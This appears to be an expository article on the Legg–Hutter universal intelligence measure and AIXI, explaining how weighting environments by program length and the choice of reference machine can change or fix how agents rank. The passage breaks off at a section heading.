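# Universal intelligence measures and their dependence on the chosen distribution of environments

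## Scoring an agent across many environments

A universal intelligence measure is a formula that gives any agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, a single score for its average success across a very large class of situations. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter presented the best-known one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), basing it on the definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The average depends on which situations it includes and how much weight each one gets. This raises the old question of whether one number can express how intelligent an agent is, or only how well it does in a chosen set of situations.

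*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that researchers hold, often without stating them. Realism is the belief in one universal capacity that all systems have to some degree, and pluralism is the belief in many capacities that make sense only in their own context. One of the paper's examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist holds that ants and forest animals solve the same problem by different means, while a pluralist denies that the problem is the same.

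If intelligence is one capacity, an AI that outscores people in general should also outdo them in politics or war. But if its scores hold only for a particular set of situations, that conclusion needs separate evidence about politics and war.

### Agent, environment and reward

Legg and Hutter took their framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. On each turn, an agent sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

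Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, two fifty-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the winnings (a dollar or nothing) are the reward. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out.

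An agent is a rule that maps everything seen and done so far to the next action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this rule a policy. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, and Legg and Hutter explicitly allow it to be a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. An environment is a rule that maps the history so far to the probabilities of the next observation and reward. For example, if the agent has to guess how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed, a guess of one wins with probability 1/2, and a guess of either zero or two wins with probability 1/4.

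The environment sets the agent's goal by determining what earns a reward. Similarly, a dog trainer, who cannot explain a trick to the dog, conveys what to do with well-timed treats. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) conceded that a separate goal system between the agent and the environment would be more accurate, but they made it part of the environment for convenience. As a result, a choice of environments is also a choice of goals. For example, chess with a reward for losing is a different environment from chess with a reward for winning.

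### Value and the weight of time

An agent's value in an environment is its expected total reward there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the coin game with fair coins, a player that always guesses one head averages 0.50 per round, and a player that always guesses two heads averages 0.25. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, exactly one head comes up in 18% of rounds and two heads in 81%, so the first player's average drops to 0.18 and the second's rises to 0.81. A third player, which counts heads and changes its guess when the coins look biased, loses some early rounds but ends up near the best possible rate in both games. Legg and Hutter wanted a high score to reflect this kind of flexibility.

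An agent's average reward per cycle doesn't show when it earned those rewards. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36, and the explorer doesn't catch up until cycle 640. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

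The standard device is discounting. A discount parameter γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward by a further factor of γ for every step of delay, and the value becomes the expectation of

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards in successive cycles and the factor (1 − γ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps ahead is worth about 0.42 now, and one that lies a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.004. The effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), here 20 cycles. With this γ the quick agent has a value of 0.90 and the explorer one of about 0.21. With γ = 0.999 the explorer wins, at about 0.94 to 0.90.

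A universal measure shouldn't have a free parameter that can reverse a ranking, as the discount factor γ can, and no fixed horizon suits every task (looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess). Legg and Hutter therefore dropped γ and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that value is the expected sum of rewards. This doesn't remove the preference between early and late rewards. Each environment now determines how its rewards are spread over time, and the balance between patience and haste depends on how much weight the measure gives to environments that reward haste.

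### Two agents in three environments

To show how the weights affect an agent's overall score, the following example takes two agents' values in three environments and combines them using two sets of weights.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Score with weights 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
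| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.525 | 0.625 |

Each score is the sum of weight times value over the environments. Under the first weights, agent 1 scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.60. Moving a quarter of the weight from environment 1 to environment 3 reverses the ranking, although neither agent has changed. Environment 2 doesn't affect the ranking because the agents tie there. Agent 1 leads exactly when environment 1 weighs more than 1.4 times as much as environment 3.

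Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. An agent with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 would match or beat both rivals in every environment, so no positive weights could put it behind. Decision theorists say that such an option dominates the others. Dominance is rare, however. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) cite a standard textbook for the point that the best action generally differs from one state of the world to the next.

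Two other criteria, maximin and minimax regret, need no weights. Maximin judges an option by its worst case. Agent 1's worst value is 0.1 and agent 2's is 0.4, so agent 2 wins. Minimax regret judges an option by its largest shortfall from the best available option. This is 0.7 for agent 1 (in environment 3) and 0.5 for agent 2 (in environment 1), so agent 2 wins again. If environment 3 is removed, however, agent 1 wins on both criteria, so the result still depends on which environments are included. Including every computable environment doesn't solve this problem for maximin, because at least one of them never gives any reward, and all agents tie at zero there.

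Another option is to report several scores instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates test questions on 19 dimensions of cognitive demand and sets a model's ability on each at the level where it succeeds half the time. The resulting profile is much like a row of the table above before any weighting. It keeps more information than a single score, but it does not determine which of two agents is better overall when each scores higher on some dimensions.

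A general score can also be a score in one particular environment, so it differs less from a local score than it seems to. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* for measures that multiply an agent's value in each environment by a weight and add up the results. If the weights sum to 1 and the running total of rewards stays within fixed bounds, there is a single environment in which every agent's value equals its overall score. For example, suppose a lottery picks one of three environments at the start, with chances of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the agent isn't told which. Agent 1's expected value in this mixed environment is 0.60, the same as its overall score. The weights determine which mixed environment the general score measures performance in.

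### Why an infinite class rules out equal weights

Counting every environment equally is the obvious neutral choice, and it works with three environments (agent 2 would win, 0.57 to 0.50). However, Legg and Hutter wanted the largest reasonable class, so they chose all environments that a computer program can describe. This class is infinite and has no upper limit on complexity. It includes environments that involve chance, because a program can specify the probabilities of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the tosses.

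Equal weights cannot add up to 1 over an infinite list, as the philosopher of science John Norton explains in *The Infinite Lottery*. If each weight is above zero, however small, the total is infinite, and if each weight is zero, the total is zero.

Mathematicians have found ways to give infinitely many items equal weight, but each has a drawback. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, gave up the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes must add up to the probability of them all together. Each item can then have weight zero while the whole list has weight 1, but success in any finite number of environments adds nothing to an agent's score. One could instead average over the first n environments on the list and let n grow, but the result depends on the order of the list. Norton points out that even numbers make up half of 1, 2, 3, 4 and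 so on, but only a third of the same numbers listed with two odd ones before each even one. An agent that succeeds in exactly the even-numbered environments would score 1/2 with the first order and 1/3 with the second. Some agents would have no score because the average never settles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of numbers with an odd number of digits, whose share keeps swinging between about 10% and 90% as the list lengthens. The same article describes a newer approach that uses infinitely small weights, which are equal and above zero but are not ordinary real numbers.

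Anyone who wants ordinary weights that add up to 1 must therefore favour some environments over others. Some finite group of environments will always hold at least 99% of the total weight, and the infinitely many others will share the rest. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's Legg–Hutter score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Testing agents on a finite sample does not avoid the issue. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody can list every environment, let alone test an agent in all of them, so the tested environments will differ systematically from those the agent actually meets.

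### Program length as a source of weights

Legg and Hutter took their weights from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can emulate every other Turing machine when given a suitable program. Programs are strings of bits, and the universal machine chosen as the standard for measuring their lengths is called the reference machine.

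The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

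The complexity K of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Legg and Hutter give each environment a weight of 2 to the power −K, so each additional bit halves the weight. These weights form a prior, meaning a weighting set before any evidence comes in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) illustrates a prior of this family by imagining a universal machine fed with random bits. Any particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs turn up more often than long ones. An agent's Legg–Hutter intelligence is the average of its values under these weights. The agent with the highest possible score is a theoretical construction called AIXI, and the current book-length treatment of it is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024).

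The argument for favouring short programs is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Dominitz and Manski, however, know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true, and they note that simple and complex things exist side by side throughout nature.

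Their objection has merit, but part of the preference for short programs needs no foundation in nature. Only finitely many programs have any given length, so every weighting that adds up to 1 must eventually give very little weight to long programs. This constraint doesn't determine how soon that happens or how to rank the environments that come before it. The halving rule fixes both by stipulation, using program lengths that depend on the reference machine.

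Suppose a toy machine has only three programs, where 0 runs environment 1, 10 runs environment 2 and 11 runs environment 3. If each bit in a program halves its environment's weight, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and agent 1 ranks first. On a second toy machine that swaps the programs for environments 1 and 3, the weights become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and agent 2 ranks first.

Real reference machines are universal, which limits such effects. Switching from one to another changes program lengths by at most a constant and weights by at most a fixed factor, though *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) warns that the factor may be large. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists have usually treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant because they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. But Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2006 that the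 ranking of two agents can depend on the machine. In the three-environment example, changing the length of one program by one bit is enough to reverse the ranking.

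## How Legg–Hutter intelligence and AIXI are built

Legg and Hutter turned each phrase of their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into part of a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's Legg–Hutter intelligence. The "ability to achieve" becomes V(π, μ), the agent's value in the environment. Goals have no separate symbol because each environment's rewards define its goal. The "wide range of environments" becomes the class of environments in the sum, each weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). These weights add up to at most 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

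The formula does not account for how an agent arrives at its actions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if it earned a high score. They also left out efficiency, arguing that nobody would consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

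### Which environments count

There are far more possible environments than programs, so most environments have no finite description. No computer could run a test in them, and most of them have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Legg and Hutter therefore kept only computable environments.

Critics objected that the physical universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter answered that no known law of physics, including quantum theory, is uncomputable in the relevant sense. Even if someone discovered an uncomputable process, computable approximations would still describe the world accurately in a huge range of situations.

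The cap of 1 on total reward suits a game such as chess, but it seems odd when the environment is the whole world, which has no built-in rewards or running total. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the world's state, so the cap belongs to the goal system, which they included in the environment. They did not want to move that system into the agent, because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

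Legg and Hutter also had to decide what the weights should depend on. They distinguish complexity from difficulty, and call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. A complex environment can therefore be easy, although psychologists often describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. For example, an environment with an intricate structure might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing succeeds in it.

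Legg and Hutter weight environments by their complexity because they wanted the measure to reward the use of Occam's razor, which ranks explanations of the environment rather than ways of succeeding in it. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) allowed that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution might have some merit. This would give a different measure, with its own ranking of agents.

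### How some simple agents rank

An agent that acts at random scores low, but above zero, because some environments give rewards regardless of what it does. A simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pair of observation and action does better. 90% of the time it picks the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some regularity that this agent can exploit and the random one cannot.

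The table learner fails in an environment that rewards an action only if it differs from the previous one, because its table doesn't record previous actions. A learner that remembers two steps can succeed there. But both learners are short-sighted, which is a weakness in an environment modeled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing in cycle k gives nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle gives 2^(−k−1). An agent that always rests receives a total of 1/16, while one that keeps climbing and sliding receives 1/3. An agent has to look two rewards ahead to find the better plan.

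The argument for this ordering is informal because nobody can calculate the scores. A longer memory also takes more experience to fill, so the two-step learner could fall behind where a short memory is enough. In both of these environments, the available reward halves every cycle. After ten cycles less than 0.001 remains, so an agent that takes longer than that to learn gains almost nothing from learning.

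Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the table learner. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. In the formula, Deep Blue's value is very high in one environment, but that environment has a tiny weight. If the shortest program for chess has 500 bits, perfect play adds at most 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to the score. Nearly all of Deep Blue's score comes from other environments, where Legg and Hutter assume it does nothing useful.

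Legg also compared Deep Blue with an agent that can learn to predict only two sequences, 0000… and 1111…. This agent scores higher than Deep Blue because the sequences have much shorter programs than chess. Legg conceded that this is counter-intuitive, but thought that such cases arise only with specialised artificial agents, since any person who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. He concluded that AI research had gone backwards by this measure as it turned to increasingly specialised systems.

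Where humans rank is an open question. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised to process information from the human senses. They thought humans might not score that high compared with some learning algorithms. Success in the situations people face therefore doesn't guarantee a high Υ.

### Building AIXI

AIXI builds on a method Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s for predicting a sequence without knowing what produces it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the probability of a string of bits as the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that string, where a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). The probability of the next bit is the probability of the string with that bit added, divided by the probability of the string so far. This excludes programs whose output conflicts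 with the data and gives the most weight to the shortest of those that remain.

This predictor learns any computable sequence, and Hutter gives a bound on its errors. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the squared differences between 1 and the probability assigned to each correct bit add up to no more than about 35, however long the sequence runs. The predictor can therefore give the correct bit a probability below one half at most 138 times.

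Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Hutter's extension was to let the programs read an agent's actions as well, and to have them return observations and rewards. The weighted average of all these programs is the universal mixture, written ξ (xi). AIXI treats this mixture as its model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice in cycle k in one line, which in slightly shortened form is

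aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Each "max" runs over the possible actions in one cycle, and the Σ after it runs over the observations and rewards that might follow. The last Σ adds the weights of all programs q that would produce the whole history from those actions. AIXI in effect searches every possible future up to m, the last cycle of its life, assuming it will also choose the best action in each later cycle.

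For example, an agent has four rounds, and in each it presses a left or a right button. Left always gives a reward of 0.1. Right gives nothing in environment A and 0.25 in environment B. B's program is one bit longer than A's, so after rescaling the weights to add up to 1, A has weight 2/3 and B has 1/3. Pressing right once has an expected reward of about 0.083, which is less than left gives, but it also reveals which environment the agent is in. In B the agent can then keep pressing right for a total of 1.0, and in A it can switch to left for a total of 0.3. The expected total is 0.53, against 0.40 for pressing left every time, so AIXI starts with the right button. AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity, because exploration follows from maximising the expected total reward.

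If B's program is three bits longer than A's, the weights become 8/9 and 1/9, and the expected total reward from trying the right button falls to 0.38. AIXI therefore presses left four times. Left gives the same reward in both environments, so AIXI never learns which one it is in. If it is in B, it misses more than half of the available reward. Less favorable weights can lead to much larger failures.

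### Why AIXI has the highest score

Legg–Hutter intelligence uses the same weights as the universal mixture, so an agent's overall score equals its value in the mixture, treated as a single environment. Legg writes this as Υ(π) = V(π, ξ). AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises V(π, ξ), so no agent can have a higher Υ. The proof requires dropping discounting from AIXI and capping total reward, as the measure does.

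The guarantee that AIXI scores highest also requires the agent and the measure to use the same weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that AIXI has the maximum intelligence if it shares its reference machine with the measure. In the two-button example, the agent that always presses left scores 0.40 and the explorer scores 0.38 when the measure's weights are 8/9 and 1/9. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, they score 0.40 and 0.53. Each set of weights has its own AIXI, which may not score highest under a different set.

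AIXI's top rank is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Hutter acknowledged this and compared AIXI to standard solutions in Bayesian statistics. People accept those solutions as optimal because they maximise expected reward under a reasonable starting assumption, so the argument depends on whether AIXI's starting assumption is reasonable.

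Other theorems about AIXI do not involve Υ. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Legg cautioned that many agents may have this property, and that all general agents might perform poorly even if AIXI has it.

Legg and Hutter stated a stronger result about learning in 2007, writing that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can possibly do so. The theorem in Legg's thesis is narrower. If some agent, or sequence of agents, eventually performs as well in a class of environments as if it had known the environment from the start, then an agent whose mixture contains only that class will do so too. For a different class, the agent is different. In the 2012 article, Hutter accordingly credits the property to "a variant" of AIXI.

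No agent can have this property in every computable environment. Legg repeats Hutter's example of two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent failure. Swapping the doors gives a second environment, and either choice leads to permanent failure in one of the two. Even when mistakes are not permanent, learning can be slow. If one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward and the rest do nothing, ten bits are enough to specify the right button, but an agent may have to press 1,023 wrong ones first.

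### Why nobody can compute Υ or AIXI

Finding the complexity K of an environment requires checking what every shorter program does. Some programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that only need more time. A longer search may turn up a shorter program and lower the estimate of K, but it can never confirm that no shorter one exists. Both Υ and AIXI depend on such program lengths. Hutter describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable, which means that a computer that kept revising its answer would eventually settle on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had.

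Searching through possible futures would be impractical even without this obstacle. With two actions and two possible responses in each cycle, there are about 10⁶⁰ histories of 100 cycles. Hutter also constructed a computable version, AIXItl, which outranks every other agent limited to program length l and computing time t. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l, and 2^l is about 10³⁰ for programs of 100 bits.

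MC-AIXI-CTW is a more practical descendant of AIXI because it narrows the class of environments, replacing the mixture of all programs with a much smaller family of models that a computer can handle. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without access to the rules.

Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable definition by comparing it to the definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity, and no finite set of tests can establish that. If the tests defined randomness, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define intelligence as well as they can and then look for better tests. On this view, estimating Υ in practice, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts to do, is a separate task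 from defining it.

### How far simple environments dominate

Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 30 bits more than another counts about a billionth as much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* lists two problems with the measure: environments with up to 100 bits dominate it because of this weighting, and it depends on the reference machine.

Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight of a single environment, but the number of environments grows with complexity. Suppose a machine can describe an environment built around any string of n bits, using n bits for the string and about 2 log₂ n bits to encode its length. There are 2ⁿ such environments and each weighs about 2⁻ⁿ/n², so together they weigh about 1/n². The group with 100-bit strings then has a quarter of the weight of the group with 50-bit strings, although each of its members weighs 2⁵² times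 less. The total weight of complex environments therefore shrinks much more slowly than the weight of a single environment, and how much of it lies beyond 100 bits depends on the machine.

The objection is still right about any particular complex environment. Chess, a stock market or a parliament would each have negligible weight, so specializing in one of them adds almost nothing to an agent's score. An agent can gain much from complex environments only through skills that work in a great many of them. This fits Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring generality, but it also means that the measure gives no special weight to the environments people care about, unless those environments have short programs.

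### The dispute over Occam's razor

An agent's observations usually fit many possible environments, so it needs something besides the observations to decide which are likely. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because, they argue, people generally regard preferring the simplest explanation as the intelligent choice. Their evidence includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the correct answer continues the simplest pattern of shapes.

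Legg and Hutter also argue that using Occam's razor well can show more intelligence than succeeding. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. An intelligent player will have settled on "Yes" by the thirteenth note, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who gives that answer in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards the intelligent player on average, even though the other player does better here.

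Dominitz and Manski call such appeals to Occam's razor misguided because "simplicity" is a vague word that people interpret very differently. K has an exact meaning once someone has chosen a reference machine, so this objection doesn't apply directly to Υ, but it does apply to the choice of machine.

Dominitz and Manski also question why anyone should pick a single explanation when several fit the evidence, instead of reporting what each predicts. AIXI keeps every explanation that fits, and several slightly complex ones can together outweigh a simple one. But it combines them using fixed weights, and Dominitz and Manski are equally critical of weights that have no credible basis.

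Their more serious objection is still that treating simple environments as more likely has no foundation. They accept that preferring simplicity can help a machine learning program generalise from its data. They cite the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who justifies this preference as a means to reliable learning without assuming that the truth is simple. Legg and Hutter's examples do not provide the missing foundation. Test writers choose questions with simple answers, so success on an intelligence test shows what they reward rather than how simple the world is. A high Υ cannot support Occam's razor either, because Υ by definition favours simple environments.

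Solomonoff's result offers a partial defence, because the limit on his predictor's errors holds for every computable sequence, not just simple ones, though it rises with the sequence's complexity. With poorly chosen weights, the predictor makes some extra mistakes, which it corrects as it sees more data. An agent that acts has no such protection, because its actions affect which data it gets. In the two-button example, the agent that always presses left never sees the evidence that would make it switch. The choice of weights is therefore much harder to justify for AIXI and Υ than for prediction.

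### What Legg and Hutter claimed about objectivity

In 2007 Legg and Hutter wrote that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria" and is in no way centred on humans, because it rests on computation. All proposed models of computation had turned out to be equally powerful, so computation seemed fundamental rather than the product of a particular culture.

In the same list of virtues, under "Unbiased", they repeated their 2006 concession that the reference machine can affect how agents rank, and admitted that they had not entirely removed bias. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple, and reported that natural choices of machine made little difference to the order of their simple examples, but they proved neither point. One universal machine can imitate another with a fixed translation program, which they expected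 to be short for reasonable machines. But a 20-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and in the two-button example a factor of four is enough to change what AIXI does.

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine and mentioned an attempt to identify the simplest machines, but added that "an elegant solution to this problem has not yet been found". In an article five years later, Hutter still described the measure as formal, objective and non-anthropocentric. The article's definition of AIXI leaves the reader to choose "any reasonable" universal machine.

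## What proofs show when the reference machine changes

The invariance theorem is the usual reason for leaving the choice of universal machine open. It states that for any two universal machines there is a number c such that the Kolmogorov complexity of every object on one machine is within c bits of its complexity on the other. The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes the first machine behave like the second. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest program for an object on the second machine gives a program that produces the same object on the first. The combined program is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object. An interpreter in the opposite direction gives the other half of the bound.

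*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with programming languages. Measuring complexity in LISP instead of Python changes the result by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the object is. The theorem requires machines that can run each other's programs after a fixed prefix, and not every universal machine can do this. One machine in the notes reads its input as rows of ones, so a program that takes 20 bits elsewhere can take about a million symbols.

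### Why compression and prediction are safe

If a file has a complexity of about a million bits, a 1,000-bit interpreter changes that figure by at most 0.1%. For an object with a 50-bit program, the same interpreter could add up to 20 times the original figure. The lecture notes call the constant irrelevant because it makes no difference for strings that are long enough. But the individual environments with the most weight in Υ have the shortest programs, and for them the constant can matter a great deal.

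Prediction is safe from a change of reference machine for a different reason. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* explains that the limit on the total error of Solomonoff's predictor is proportional to K, the length of the shortest program for the sequence. If that program grows from 100 bits to 110 on the new machine, the maximum number of wrong guesses rises from 138 to 152, even if the sequence runs for billions of bits. The change divides the weight of the correct program by about 1,000, but the limit depends on the logarithm of the weight, so it rises by only a tenth.

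This protection has limits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large, although the bound remains finite for every computable sequence. The protection also weakens when a predictor only approximates Solomonoff's, as any practical one must. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* considers a predictor trained with the weights of one machine and tested with those of another. In the bound on the predictor's average error, changing the machine multiplies the approximation error by up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10.

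### How little the theorem gives agents

An agent's score depends on the weights themselves rather than on their logarithms. If each environment's program gets at most c bits longer, each weight shrinks by a factor of 2^c at most. The agent's value in each environment stays the same, so its new score Υ′ satisfies

Υ′(π) ≥ 2^(−c) Υ(π).

With c = 10, this guarantees only that a score of 0.5 will stay above about 0.0005. The corresponding upper limit is 512, which adds no information because scores cannot exceed 1.

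The theorem doesn't guarantee that rankings stay the same either. One agent's score might shrink by a factor of 1,024 while another's grows by the same factor, so the leader is certain to stay ahead only if its score is more than about a million times the other's. But some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does. If one of them has a program of 20 bits or fewer, every agent scores at least about a millionth, so no agent's score can exceed another's by the required factor.

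*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, says that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, because translation adds only a constant to program length. It adds that the choice may matter in practice. For agents the choice also matters in theory, because adding a constant to a program's length multiplies its weight by a factor that does not become negligible in any limit.

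### One environment can fix the score

The inequality shows only that the theorem does not rule out large changes. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that such changes do occur. He showed that for any environment there is a universal machine on which every agent's score is half its value in that environment, plus an arbitrarily small amount.

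His construction starts from an ordinary universal machine and changes how it reads programs. If the chosen environment is chess, the one-bit program 1 runs chess on the new machine. Programs that start with one to ten zeros followed by a 1 never halt. A program that starts with eleven zeros does what the rest of it would do on the ordinary machine. The new machine is still universal because it can run any ordinary program with eleven zeros added to the front.

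Chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2. The other environments together weigh at most 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. An agent with a value of 0.9 at chess therefore scores between 0.45 and 0.4505, whatever it does elsewhere. An agent that masters every other environment but has a value of zero at chess scores no more than 0.0005. Deep Blue's skill at chess added almost nothing to its score when chess had a 500-bit program, but on this machine it accounts for nearly all of the score and puts Deep Blue close to the top. Hibbard concluded that the measure needs some restriction on the reference machine to avoid bias toward particular environments.

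Hibbard also pointed out that another agent can outscore AIXI in this way. In principle, someone could tabulate AIXI's actions for any number of cycles and define an environment that gives no reward for those actions and full reward for another agent's. If rewards in those early cycles make up most of an agent's value, the other agent scores higher than AIXI under a reference machine that gives this environment half the weight. This does not contradict AIXI's maximal score, because this AIXI takes its weights from a different machine.

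### Mixing in a chosen environment

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, took these results much further and called their own findings "entirely negative". They used a version of Υ with discounted rewards, rescaled so that values again lie between 0 and 1. Most of their proofs use the fact that if all the weights in a universal mixture are multiplied by 0.001 and the remaining 0.999 is given to a single computable environment, the result is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. A machine can produce such weights by giving the favoured environment a very short program and making the programs for all the others slightly longer.

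In their example, the favoured environment offers two first actions. One leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 in every cycle afterwards, and the other to hell, where it is always 0. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, an agent that chooses heaven scores above 0.999 and one that chooses hell scores below 0.001. No deterministic agent can score in between. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, added that agents that randomise can. For instance, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its first action scores about 0.5, whatever it does afterwards.

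The same environment can give AIXI a score close to the minimum. An AIXI that uses some ordinary reference machine might start by pressing the left button. A measure can give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where left leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. Under that measure, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with another button scores at least 0.999, even if it does nothing sensible afterwards. AIXI receives no information before it has to choose, so its low score doesn't reveal a defect in its reasoning.

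### A machine on which all actions are equally good

Leike and Hutter's next construction gives the same score to every agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles, meaning that rewards after cycle m don't count. For simplicity, suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. On the new machine, the first m bits of each program are a scrambling key and the rest is an ordinary program. In each cycle, the machine combines the agent's action with the corresponding bit of the key using exclusive or (xor), which leaves the action unchanged if the bit is 0 and swaps 0 and 1 if the bit is 1. The ordinary program receives only the scrambled action.

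With m = 2, the keys are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and all four have equal weight for any given program. If the agent plays 1 and then 0, the program receives 10, 11, 00 and 01 respectively. If the agent plays 0 twice, it receives 00, 01, 10 and 11. These are the same four sequences with the same total weights, so the expected reward is the same. The agent can't do better by adapting, because learning about the first bit of the key doesn't help it predict the second.

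Every agent is therefore optimal on this machine, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call these weights the indifference prior. The construction also works for more than two actions if the key shifts the agent's choice cyclically through the options. But it must match the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m cycles on the same machine, the extra actions reach the program unscrambled and agents can differ again.

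The machine is also odd because it has no program of m bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter note that prediction has a similar problem on such a machine. The limit on the number of errors depends on program length, so when every program is longer than m bits, the limit doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m predictions. For prediction, though, the problem goes away as the sequence gets longer.

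### A machine that makes AIXI dogmatic

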